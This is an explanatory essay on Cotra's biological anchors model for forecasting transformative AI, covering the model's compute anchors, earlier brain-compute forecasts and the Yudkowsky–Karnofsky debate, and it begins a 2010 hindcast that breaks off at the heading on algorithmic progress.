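# What the biological anchors model would have forecast from 2010 or 2016

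## How the biological anchors model turns compute into a date

The biological anchors model is a method for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra set it out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a four-part draft she wrote at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for work on the risks of advanced AI. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, projected how much the best-funded developer could buy in each later year, and looked for the first year in which that developer could buy enough. Her central estimate was about 2050.

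When Cotra announced the draft in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that its numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media. Even so, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, noted in a 2022 summary that, anecdotally, people were already using the results in AI governance work. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises the draft for predicting the AI boom but finds a forecast centred on the 2050s implausible. Cotra had already moved her own estimate from 2050 to 2040 by August 2022.

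A forecast can miss because its method was wrong or because its inputs were, and a single forecast isn't enough to tell which. Running the same method from other years can help. For the biological anchors model, this means calculating the date it would have given in 2010 or 2016, using compute prices, training budgets and rates of progress that a well-informed person could have believed at the time. This is a hindcast, a forecast computed today from the inputs of an earlier year (the vantage year) and then compared with what happened.

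Cotra uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with Daniel Filan, she defined this as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubles in two and a half years instead of about twenty-five. The biological anchors model estimates when somebody could afford to train a single AI model that would bring about this change if copied and put to work everywhere, rather than when the change itself would happen. Transformative AI could arrive sooner if developers achieve it with a collection of specialised systems, or later if they have the compute but lack the data or the training environments. Cotra thought the difference between the two dates was considerable, though smaller than the uncertainty within the model.

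A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used in a training run. The notation 1e31 means a 1 followed by 31 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra starts from the human brain because it is the one working example of general intelligence. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had written a report on how much computing power it takes to match a brain, and she took from it a central estimate of about 1e15 FLOP per second. The estimate is based on the activity of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Each synapse fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second, and matching each firing takes perhaps one to ten FLOP. Computation also happens inside neurons, but synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so the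 activity inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as many FLOP as a synapse's firing to make up most of the total.

Many people find this too simple and suspect that the brain does more computation somewhere. Cotra told Filan that Carlsmith considered many possible sources of extra computation, talked to experts, and found most of these sources not very plausible. She used his figure but kept a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty around it.

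She then made the model ten times bigger than the brain. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might save one order of magnitude. But engineers usually build things less efficiently than evolution does, often by a couple of orders of magnitude. For example, a camera is bulkier than an eye, has fewer megapixels and costs more to make. The net result is about 1e16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. A language model takes in three or four words of text in that time.

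Running a model of that size is cheap next to training it. For the anchors that rest on brain size, Cotra computes the training cost as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. H is the "effective horizon", roughly the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. K × P^α is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires. Cotra got P by assuming that a transformative model would have about the same ratio of computation to parameters as the largest networks of 2020, which gives about 3e14. The form of the data term comes from experiments on how the need for data grows with model size. She used an exponent of about 0.8 and, in a worked example, a K of 1,700.

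That example concerns a model that could learn a new video game as fast as a person does. The model has 3e9 parameters and uses 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee and a mouse, and each lesson lasts an hour. The formula then gives 3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 2e25 FLOP. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra thought optimistic for 2020, that would cost about $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had paid it.

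H is the term she was least sure of. Her argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and ordinary training doesn't come close to producing that ability. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, went through the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still less useful than a human at almost any language-based job. Humans got their ability to learn from natural selection, which gets feedback about once a generation. If developers have to reproduce that process, each round of feedback could take months or years.

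The case for a short horizon is that developers may not need to train models on long tasks. Human graders can reward steps that they already know lead somewhere good, so training doesn't have to wait for the distant result. A long piece of reasoning may break down into short ones, and some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones. Cotra used a toy calculation to show how much the average horizon depends on the mix of training examples. A fixed share of the examples goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to horizons of about 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20 percent and 15 minutes if it is 80 percent.

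### Six anchors, one distribution

An anchor is a biological quantity used to estimate the unknown amount of compute needed for training. Three of Cotra's six anchors use the formula above with different horizons, and the other three are based on the human lifetime, the genome and evolution.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to about age 32, times roughly 1,000 | 1e28 | 5% |
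| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, lessons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes, lessons of 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network, lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network, lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
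| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor allows | – | 10% |

The table follows Cotra's own text because Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short- and long-horizon anchors and gives some medians that differ from hers by an order of magnitude.

Each median comes from a wide distribution. Multiplying the central values in the formula gives about 2e35 FLOP for the medium horizon, several times the 3e34 in the table. This may be because Cotra drew every factor from a range, and uneven ranges shift a median. The difference suggests that these figures are precise to an order of magnitude at best.

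The lifetime anchor gives the lowest compute estimate. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times the 1e23 used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program that mastered the video game StarCraft II. Cotra multiplied the brain figure by a thousand, partly because existing models need far more data than a child does and partly because manufactured things tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. The resulting median was 1e27 FLOP.

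She then set the probability below 1e23 FLOP to zero, because if that much compute were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one that made a great deal of money. Above 1e23, she let the probability recover gradually up to 1e27. The cut removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 1e28. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10 percent and the rest almost nothing. The cut is awkward for a hindcast because it reflects what developers had tried by 2020, so a forecaster in 2010 would have had to set it lower.

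The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact, since it would have less than a millionth as many parameters as a normal network of the same computing power. She also had some evidence against the anchor. A mouse genome is about the same size, so the anchor implies that the game-learning model would cost only a little over $2 million, yet nobody had built one.

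To estimate evolution's total computation, she multiplied about 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by about 1e25 FLOP per second, the combined computation of about 1e21 creatures with nervous systems like a nematode worm's. She considered this estimate generous because evolution is inefficient. All of AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of that history, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the first animals with neurons.

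Cotra describes the weights as judgements. She regarded the long-horizon network as the natural default and put 80 percent on either it or something needing less compute being enough. Within that 80 percent she favoured the medium horizon, because she thought the shortcuts would partly work. The final 10 percent is for the possibility that no anchor is high enough, in which case she assumed no transformative AI this century. The weighted sum of the six distributions is a single distribution for the compute requirement, the FLOP needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. It spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The median is in the medium-horizon range, since the anchors needing less compute hold 35 percent of the probability and the medium-horizon anchor holds the next 30.

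### What a developer could afford

The date when a developer can meet the requirement depends on prices, budgets and algorithms. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts on the role of compute in AI forecasts, describes how Cotra multiplies the three together and models each as growing exponentially before levelling off.

Compute price here means the number of FLOP that one dollar buys, so it rises as computing gets cheaper. Cotra put it at 4e17 in 2025, assuming that training uses only about a third of the hardware's theoretical capacity. The cost of a FLOP then halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys 1e24. The 2.5 years comes from a rough estimate of a 144-fold gain over two decades, which works out to a halving every 2.8 years. That estimate combines a factor of 3 from better transistors, a factor of 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and three separate doublings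 from cheaper production. She thought this was probably the least informed part of the model.

The training budget, which Cotra calls "willingness to spend", is the money spent on compute for the single most expensive training run. AlphaStar, the most expensive run in any published paper at the time, had cost about $1 million, and she assumed $1 billion for 2025. This is a thousandfold rise in about five years, or a doubling every six months. After 2025 the model assumes slower growth, with budgets doubling every two years until they reach 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, which itself grows by 3 percent a year. She based this ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which took around half a percent of American GDP for four years, and doubled that share because she expected AI to be worth more.

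Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra relied here on *AI and Efficiency*, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. *AI and Efficiency* measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months. The trend is based on six data points and one task. Cotra assumed much slower progress, with compute needs halving every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, and capped the total gain at between one and five orders of magnitude.

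### The year in which the two meet

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky writes that transformative AI becomes possible when AI companies can afford the training run. The compute they can afford, in FLOP, is their budget multiplied by the number of FLOP per dollar. The model's date is the year in which this amount reaches the compute required for training.

Because the requirement refers to the algorithms of 2020, the comparison has to credit later years with their better algorithms. Effective compute does that: it is affordable compute times the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year, in this case 2020. All three factors grow exponentially until they approach their ceilings, so the problem becomes a matter of addition once everything is in logarithms:

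years to wait = (log₁₀ of the requirement − log₁₀ of effective compute now) ÷ (yearly growth of price + budget + algorithms)

with each growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. Something that doubles every T years grows by 0.30/T orders of magnitude a year. Cotra's inputs, with a three-year halving for algorithms, come to 0.12 for price, 0.15 for budgets and 0.10 for algorithms, or 0.37 in all. Budgets are the largest of the three while they last.

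In Cotra's model, a developer spends $1 billion in 2025 at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4e26 FLOP. Five years of algorithmic progress make this worth about 1.3e27 FLOP in 2020 terms. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3e34 FLOP, which is 7.4 orders of magnitude more. Growth in spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency together adds 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap would take 20 years, until 2045. But the model caps spending at 1 percent of American GDP, which was about $21 trillion in 2020. A budget that doubles every two years reaches that cap, by then about $400 billion, in 2042. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, so the combined growth rate drops to 0.23 and the date moves to 2046.

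The same arithmetic gives median dates of 2027 for the lifetime anchor, 2035 for the short-horizon network, 2042 for the genome, 2061 for the long-horizon network and 2074 for evolution. Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress, which this hand calculation leaves out, would make at least some of these dates later. Even so, the anchors' compute requirements span thirteen orders of magnitude, while their dates span less than fifty years. An error of one order of magnitude, wherever it occurs, shifts the date by about 2.7 years while budgets are still rising and about 4.3 years once they have reached their limit.

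People remember the model's forecast for 2050. By then, the price of compute has halved ten times over 25 years, falling by a factor of about 1,000, so a dollar buys about 4e20 FLOP. A developer spending one percent of GDP, about $0.5 trillion, can therefore buy 2e32 FLOP. The compute requirement also halves ten times from 2020 to 2050 as algorithms improve, so 2e32 FLOP in 2050 is equivalent to about 2e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

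Cotra's best-guess run gives a probability of about 46 percent for 2050, which is roughly consistent with the anchors' weights and medians. Four anchors, with weights that add up to 65 percent, have medians below 2e35. One of them, the medium-horizon anchor, has a weight of 30 percent, but not much more than half of that should count, because its median is less than one order of magnitude below 2e35 and its distribution is several orders of magnitude wide. Counting exactly half brings the total to 50 percent. The tails of the other anchors partly cancel out, since some of the probability for the low-compute anchors lies above 2e35 and some of the probability for the high-compute anchors lies below it. The ceilings on algorithmic improvement lower the total a little further. An anchor that allows only one order of magnitude of improvement reaches its ceiling by about 2030 at this rate, so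 its 2050 figure is 2e33.

Published readings of the result differ slightly. Epoch AI gives 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052. Karnofsky gives about 50 percent by 2055. Cotra chose the round number 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for the first few years after 2020, when obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and too low for late in the century, by which time researchers would probably have found a path that didn't depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

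### What a rerun changes and what it keeps

Cotra's materials include a template spreadsheet as well as the ones with her best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts. The template has her price and budget figures, but its anchor weights and algorithm rows are placeholders, so running it unedited does not reproduce her forecast. The placeholders give all six anchors a weight of 17 percent, set the chance that none of them is high enough to zero, and halve every requirement every two years.

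Sources also disagree about how fast she assumed budgets would grow after 2025. The template and Epoch AI give a doubling time of 2 years, while a later table comparing her inputs with other people's gives 2.5 years. In a hand calculation, the slower growth delays the short-horizon date by about a year and the medium-horizon date by a few months. The difference hardly matters for 2050, because the budget has reached the ceiling by then either way. It matters more for a rerun in which budgets stay well below the ceiling throughout, so the doubling time has to be explicit there.

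*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The accompanying rerun of the model replaces hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency, but keeps the anchors, the 1 percent ceiling and the 3 percent GDP growth. The hindcasts for 2010 and 2016 follow this published precedent, taking prices, budgets and rates of algorithmic progress from the vantage year and keeping Cotra's medians and weights for the anchors.

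Using Cotra's compute requirement gives the imaginary forecaster of 2010 knowledge that nobody had then. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation dates from 2020, and so does much of the evidence on how the need for data grows with model size. A real forecaster in 2010 would have started from a different requirement, probably a much simpler one. But the requirement has to stay fixed to isolate the other inputs. If the anchors changed too, nobody could tell whether a change in the date came from spending or from biology. The requirement also assumes the algorithms of 2020, which were better than those of 2010, so each hindcast has to state which year's algorithms it uses and convert the requirement if necessary.

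A limited search turned up no published run of the model from either year. The hindcasts for 2010 and 2016 are therefore original calculations that use the log formula above rather than Cotra's full simulation. They give a date for a given compute requirement, not a probability for each year.

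## Forecasts from brain compute actually made before GPT-3

People were forecasting human-level AI from the brain's computation more than thirty years before Cotra's draft. Their forecasts are a useful check on any hindcast because they show which assumptions seemed natural at the time. Most of these forecasters asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap enough for somebody to use for AI, which is a simpler question than Cotra's.

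### Moravec and the price of a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known of these forecasts in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written vision programs that did a similar job. As he recalled in *The Universal Robot*, he estimated that matching a retina takes a billion calculations per second and matching a whole brain takes ten trillion (1e13). If computing kept getting cheaper at the same rate, a machine that fast would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. The two dates imply that the price halves about every 18 months.

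Later writers usually give Moravec's forecast as 2010, but that was his date for the $10 million supercomputer. His book also puts human equivalence 40 years away, which fits the $1,000 machine. His hardware forecast was close. Scott Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that by 2008 computing power had reached the level Moravec had projected for 2010.

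In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to 1e14 instructions per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching the retina should take a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He also checked the new figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he estimated for a brain, and he thought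 Kasparov could plausibly apply a similar fraction of his brainpower to the game.

By 1998 the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but he did not expect anyone to use them for human-level AI. He saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine to produce one artificial person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought such a machine would make economic sense only once its "brain" cost about $1,000. Computer performance had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Going from $20 million to $1,000 takes about 14 halvings of the price, so at one halving a year, choosing the lower budget added about 14 years to his forecast. He expected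 the $1,000 machine in the 2020s.

He had little reason to expect budgets to grow. Spending on AI researchers' computers had been falling for thirty years, and extrapolating that trend would have predicted a further fall. Researchers used the largest computers of the day in the 1950s, machines that cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, a $100,000 Vax in the early 1980s and a $10,000 workstation by the middle of that decade. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could run a million instructions per second, about the computing power AI programs had been using since 1960. Chess was an exception because IBM and other companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

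Moravec expected machines to need training. He imagined supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, which would learn from large sets of examples and pass the results on to every robot. But he did not include the computation for this training in his forecast. A computer 1,000 times as fast as his brain estimate would perform about 3e24 operations in a year. That is close to the 1e24 that Cotra calculated for a human lifetime before her adjustments, but ten orders of magnitude below her medium-horizon requirement.

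He later pushed his forecast for human-level machines out to about 2040, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected computers running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He still expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2030, which left ten or twenty years to develop human-level intelligence on that hardware.

### Kurzweil, Legg and brain emulation

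Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2e16 operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. He also expected a $1,000 computer in 2049 to have ten billion times the computing power of a brain, which would require performance to double about every nine months after 2023. His brain estimate was 20 times Cotra's, yet his date was almost thirty years earlier than hers. So a lower estimate of the brain's computation cannot explain why the early forecasts gave earlier dates.

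Kurzweil's prices explain part of it. If a computer lasts three years and does useful work with a third of its capacity, his $1,000 machine would deliver about 6e20 operations per dollar, more than a thousand times what Cotra assumed for 2025. The same calculation for Moravec's 1998 forecast gives about 3e18, less than ten times her figure.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, put more emphasis on uncertainty. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported that he expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2018 to 2036. His forecast started from the expectation that computers capable of 1e18 FLOP per second would be common by 2020. His timeline has changed little since. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he sees an even chance that by 2028 an agent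 will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects AI covering the full range of human cognition three to six years after that.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap instead considered whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of it in software. The compute required depends on how much biological detail the copy has to include, so the roadmap is better read as a range of requirements than as a single date. It is also the one case where leaving out training makes sense, because a successful scan would capture what the person had already learned, and most of the compute would go to running the copy.

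| Forecast | Brain's computation per second | Assumed price trend | Price of the computer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 1e13 | Halves about every 18 months | $10 million, then $1,000 | Before 2010, then by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 1e14 | Performance doubles about every 12 months | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2e16 | Performance doubles about every 9 months after 2023 | $1,000 | 2023 |
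| Legg, reported by Al Fin | – | 1e18 FLOP per second commonplace by 2020 | – | 2025–2028 |

In 2016, before Open Philanthropy had Cotra's model, Karnofsky published its view that there was at least a 10 percent probability of transformative AI within 20 years. He did not derive this estimate from a model of brain compute. A straight line between the probabilities Cotra's model later gave for 2030 and 2050 gives about 20 percent by 2036. Karnofsky's estimate is consistent with that figure and with many other forecasts, so it is a weak test of a hindcast from 2016.

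### Why these dates came before Cotra's

Moravec and Kurzweil compared the cost of running a brain-sized computation with the price of a computer. Cotra asked what it would cost to produce the program. Leaving this out was less strange when Moravec wrote *Mind Children* than it looks now, because researchers then typically programmed a chess machine to search through possible moves and ran it without a long and expensive training phase.

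Moravec's 1988 figures show how much difference this makes. His $10 million machine would perform about 3e20 operations in a year. Cotra's medium-horizon network needs 3e34 to train, which is 14 orders of magnitude more. If the price of computing halves every 18 months and nothing else changes, closing that gap takes 70 years, which moves his forecast from 2010 to 2080.

The early forecasters also left out growth in budgets. With $400 billion, about where spending reaches its ceiling in Cotra's model, a developer could buy 40,000 times as much compute as with $10 million. That would bring 2080 forward to 2057, and algorithmic progress would bring it forward further. On Cotra's assumptions, leaving out budget growth made the early forecasts later, but leaving out training compute made them earlier by a much larger amount.

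### Yudkowsky's argument from the record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, thought this history discredited Cotra's method too. In December 2021 he published an essay calling biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". The essay is a dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, Kurzweil, someone who has estimated evolution's total computation, and finally Open Philanthropy. Each new forecaster explains what the last one got wrong and offers a better biological quantity, but Yudkowsky thinks they all share a deeper mistake.

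In his account, when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they have almost no information about the other two. Evolution and human engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needed is a very poor guide to the amount the other needs. He compares this to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

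He also tested the model's treatment of algorithms against the past. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two or three years, they reduced it by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 techniques should then have been able to match any 2021 deep learning result with 50 times the compute. He thought this was plainly false, because before deep learning there was no standard way to get better results by using far more compute. He expected new methods to reduce the compute needed for AI below what Cotra's calculation implied, so he thought her date was probably too late.

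Finally, he cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule from the writer Charles Platt that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fits the rule. For earlier forecasts, Alexander counts gaps of 22 years for Moravec in 1988, 22 for Kurzweil in 2001, and 30 for the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1993, though Vinge knew the rule and may have been joking.

### The replies

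Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), objected that Yudkowsky had treated the model as a prediction of how developers would build AI. He saw it as closer to a soft upper bound on when transformative AI would arrive. He argued that by the time a developer can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. He applied the same reasoning to the evolution anchor, because he thought researchers could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

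An upper bound is useful only if the compute-heavy route would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and expected a network of GPT-3's design, scaled up to human size, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would be a strong contender, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. Astral Codex Ten has since agreed with Cotra on most of the assumptions her contemporaries challenged.

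Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if, for instance, AI systems improved steadily as they used more power and showed insect-like abilities at about the power of an insect's brain. He considered computation a better measure because it had both properties.

Karnofsky thought Moravec's record counted in favour of forecasting from brain compute. His own median for transformative AI was about 2060. If that turned out to be right, a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would be impressive for a technology nobody knew how to build, and much better than the common view that it was too far off to think about. But this defence depends on a date nobody knows yet, and on judging Moravec by how close he came rather than by whether his reasoning was sound.

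Karnofsky also doubted that Platt's law fitted the data. Matthew Barnett tested it on a collection of past forecasts assembled by the research group AI Impacts. His trend line implied that a forecast made in 2020 should give a date more than 30 years away. When he removed every forecast of a date after 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, the median forecast was 25 years away. Alexander concluded that the average forecast date had become later by about a year per year since 1960, but that this was not obviously true after 1980.

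The forecasts from brain compute fit the law even less well. Alexander's figure of 22 years for Moravec is based on the supercomputer date, but the $1,000 machine was up to 42 years away. Legg's dates were only 16 to 19 years away when Al Fin reported them. Whether these forecasts look suspiciously alike depends on which dates one counts.

Alexander was more sympathetic than Karnofsky to the criticism that the method measures the wrong thing. He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and decides that ships will too, once they are as big as the moon. Extending the growth of ships since the 1840s gives a date of 2052. Alexander admitted that he had adjusted the numbers to get that year and that doing so was easy.

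The researcher Carl Shulman partly persuaded him by arguing that compute for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and human research effort by only a few, so compute probably explained more of the progress. Researchers also tend to find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with them. In that case a forecast based on compute could work even if nobody could predict the methods.

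Chess gives some evidence on both sides. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with her draft, compared the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. On this measure, hardware mattered more. But the old algorithms basically cannot reach the 2015 standard of play with any amount of compute. Hindcasts that assume a steady rate of algorithmic progress therefore probably understate how much compute older methods would have needed, if those methods could have done the job at all.

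Alexander also changed the inputs to Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and dropped one of the others. He cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of Cotra's and economic growth to 2 percent a year. He lengthened the halving time for the price of compute to 3.5 years and shortened the one for algorithms to 1.5 years. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. He concluded that the changes made little difference, but some pushed the date earlier and others pushed it later, so the net shift reveals little about how much each input matters. In the end he said only that the report had moved his views by more than "literally zero".

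### What the early record can show

Supercomputers reached the scale of the brain without producing human-level AI, which counts against the idea that enough compute to run a brain is enough to produce a mind. It doesn't count against Cotra's model in the same way, because her model requires far more compute than existed in 2010. Yudkowsky would answer that each forecaster in the series had corrected the previous mistake, and that Cotra was unlikely to have corrected the last remaining one. That is a reason to be suspicious, but the series is short and the forecasts are not independent. Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing until a cheap machine matched a brain, so a flaw in that approach would affect both forecasts.

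Legg's dates for human-level AI may still prove accurate, but that wouldn't show that his reasoning was right, because his hardware forecast was too high. He expected computers capable of 1e18 FLOP per second to be commonplace by 2020. In 2022, Alexander's example of a very powerful machine was a Japanese supercomputer capable of 1e17, a tenth as much.

The early forecasters also differed on too many inputs for a comparison of their dates to show which one mattered most. Their brain estimates range from 1e13 to 2e16, a little over three orders of magnitude. The price at which they expected somebody to use the machine ranges from $1,000 to $10 million, or four orders of magnitude. At Moravec's 1988 rate of progress, the range of brain estimates shifts the forecast date by about 17 years and the range of prices shifts it by 20.

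A hindcast, which runs the model from an earlier year, would be a better test of Yudkowsky's charge. In his dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character claims that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if somebody had applied it in earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that two years before the end of the world there will be another biological estimate putting AI thirty years away. Neither Karnofsky nor Alexander ran a hindcast in reply. If the model's date moves about a year later for each year that passes, the model fits Platt's law. A date that stays near 2050 would show that the model is consistent, though it could still be wrong by the same amount every time. Karnofsky thought there was too little information in 1990 for an estimate like Cotra's to make much sense.

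## The model with inputs believable in 2010

A forecaster at the end of 2010 had more evidence to use than one in 1990, the year Karnofsky was writing about. Amazon was renting out fast processors by the hour, an economist had traced the cost of computing back to the nineteenth century, and the US president's science advisers had just published a figure for how quickly one kind of algorithm had improved. Nobody had estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model, so this original calculation has to take that estimate from Cotra. Most of the other inputs can come from sources of the period.

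### What a dollar bought

In November 2010 Amazon began renting out a machine with two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images that also suit any task where the same operation has to run on many numbers at once. AWS's *New EC2 Instance Type*, the launch post from Amazon's cloud business, gives a price of $2.10 an hour. Each GPU was an Nvidia Tesla M2050. *Amazon Offers Cluster GPU Instances* (2010) puts its peak speed at 1e12 FLOP per second in single precision, a format that stores each number in 32 bits. With Cotra's assumption that training uses a third of the theoretical capacity, the price works out as

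2 × 1e12 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds ÷ 3 ÷ $2.10 ≈ 1.1e15 FLOP per dollar

Other readings of the same price list give somewhat different answers. The AWS post quotes only the boards' speed in double precision, a more exact format in which they run about half as fast. Using that speed gives 6e14 FLOP per dollar. Network Computing's *Amazon Launches Supercomputing In The Cloud* compares the $2.10 with $1.60 for Amazon's cluster machine without GPUs, so the two GPUs added only 50 cents an hour. Somebody who could pay for the GPUs alone would get about 5e15 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's price trend gives nearly the same figure, 6e15, when extended back from 2025 by halving 4e17 six times.

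A rental price also includes the provider's profit, so Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats cloud prices as an upper bound on the cost of training. But Amazon (2010) pointed out at the launch that cost and the need for special infrastructure had kept GPUs out of reach for many organisations. An ordinary research group could have paid the rental price, so the 2010 run uses the rental figure of 1.1e15. The lowest alternative would make the final date about a year later, and the highest a little over two years earlier.

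### How fast computing was getting cheaper

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices. It measured the inflation-adjusted cost of standard tasks, from addition on early machines to suites of programs on modern ones. Performance per dollar improved by an average of 45 percent a year from 1945. The cost of a computation fell by 37 percent a year up to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, so dividing them by 2.3 gives orders of magnitude, which makes 45 percent equal to 0.20 a year and 64 percent equal to 0.28.

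Most people would have used Moore's law instead. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. According to Nordhaus, Moore later revised this to every 18 months. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for Intel's first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000, so the number actually doubled about every two years.

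| Trend a forecaster could have used in 2010 | Rate per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a computation after 1980 (Nordhaus) | 64% | 0.28 | 1.1 years |
| Moore's law in its 18-month form | 46% | 0.20 | 1.5 years |
| Performance per dollar since 1945 (Nordhaus) | 45% | 0.20 | 1.5 years |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2000 | 34% | 0.15 | 2.0 years |
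| Official price index for personal computers, 1990–2004 | 29% | 0.12 | 2.4 years |

The official index falls most slowly, but it is a poor guide to the price of a FLOP. It tracks the price of a whole computer, and much of that price is for things other than the processor. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the price of an $809 Dell desktop. The index also relies on a computer's listed features rather than on how fast it performs a task.

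The best central figure is probably 0.20, which matches both the best-known version of Moore's law and the average rate over sixty years of price data. A forecaster who gave more weight to recent decades would have chosen 0.28, and Nordhaus saw no sign of innovation slackening. One who took Moore's law to mean a doubling every two years would have chosen 0.15. All of these are faster than the 0.12 that Cotra assumed from 2025 onwards, so a 2010 forecaster would have expected faster hardware progress than she did.

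### How fast algorithms were improving

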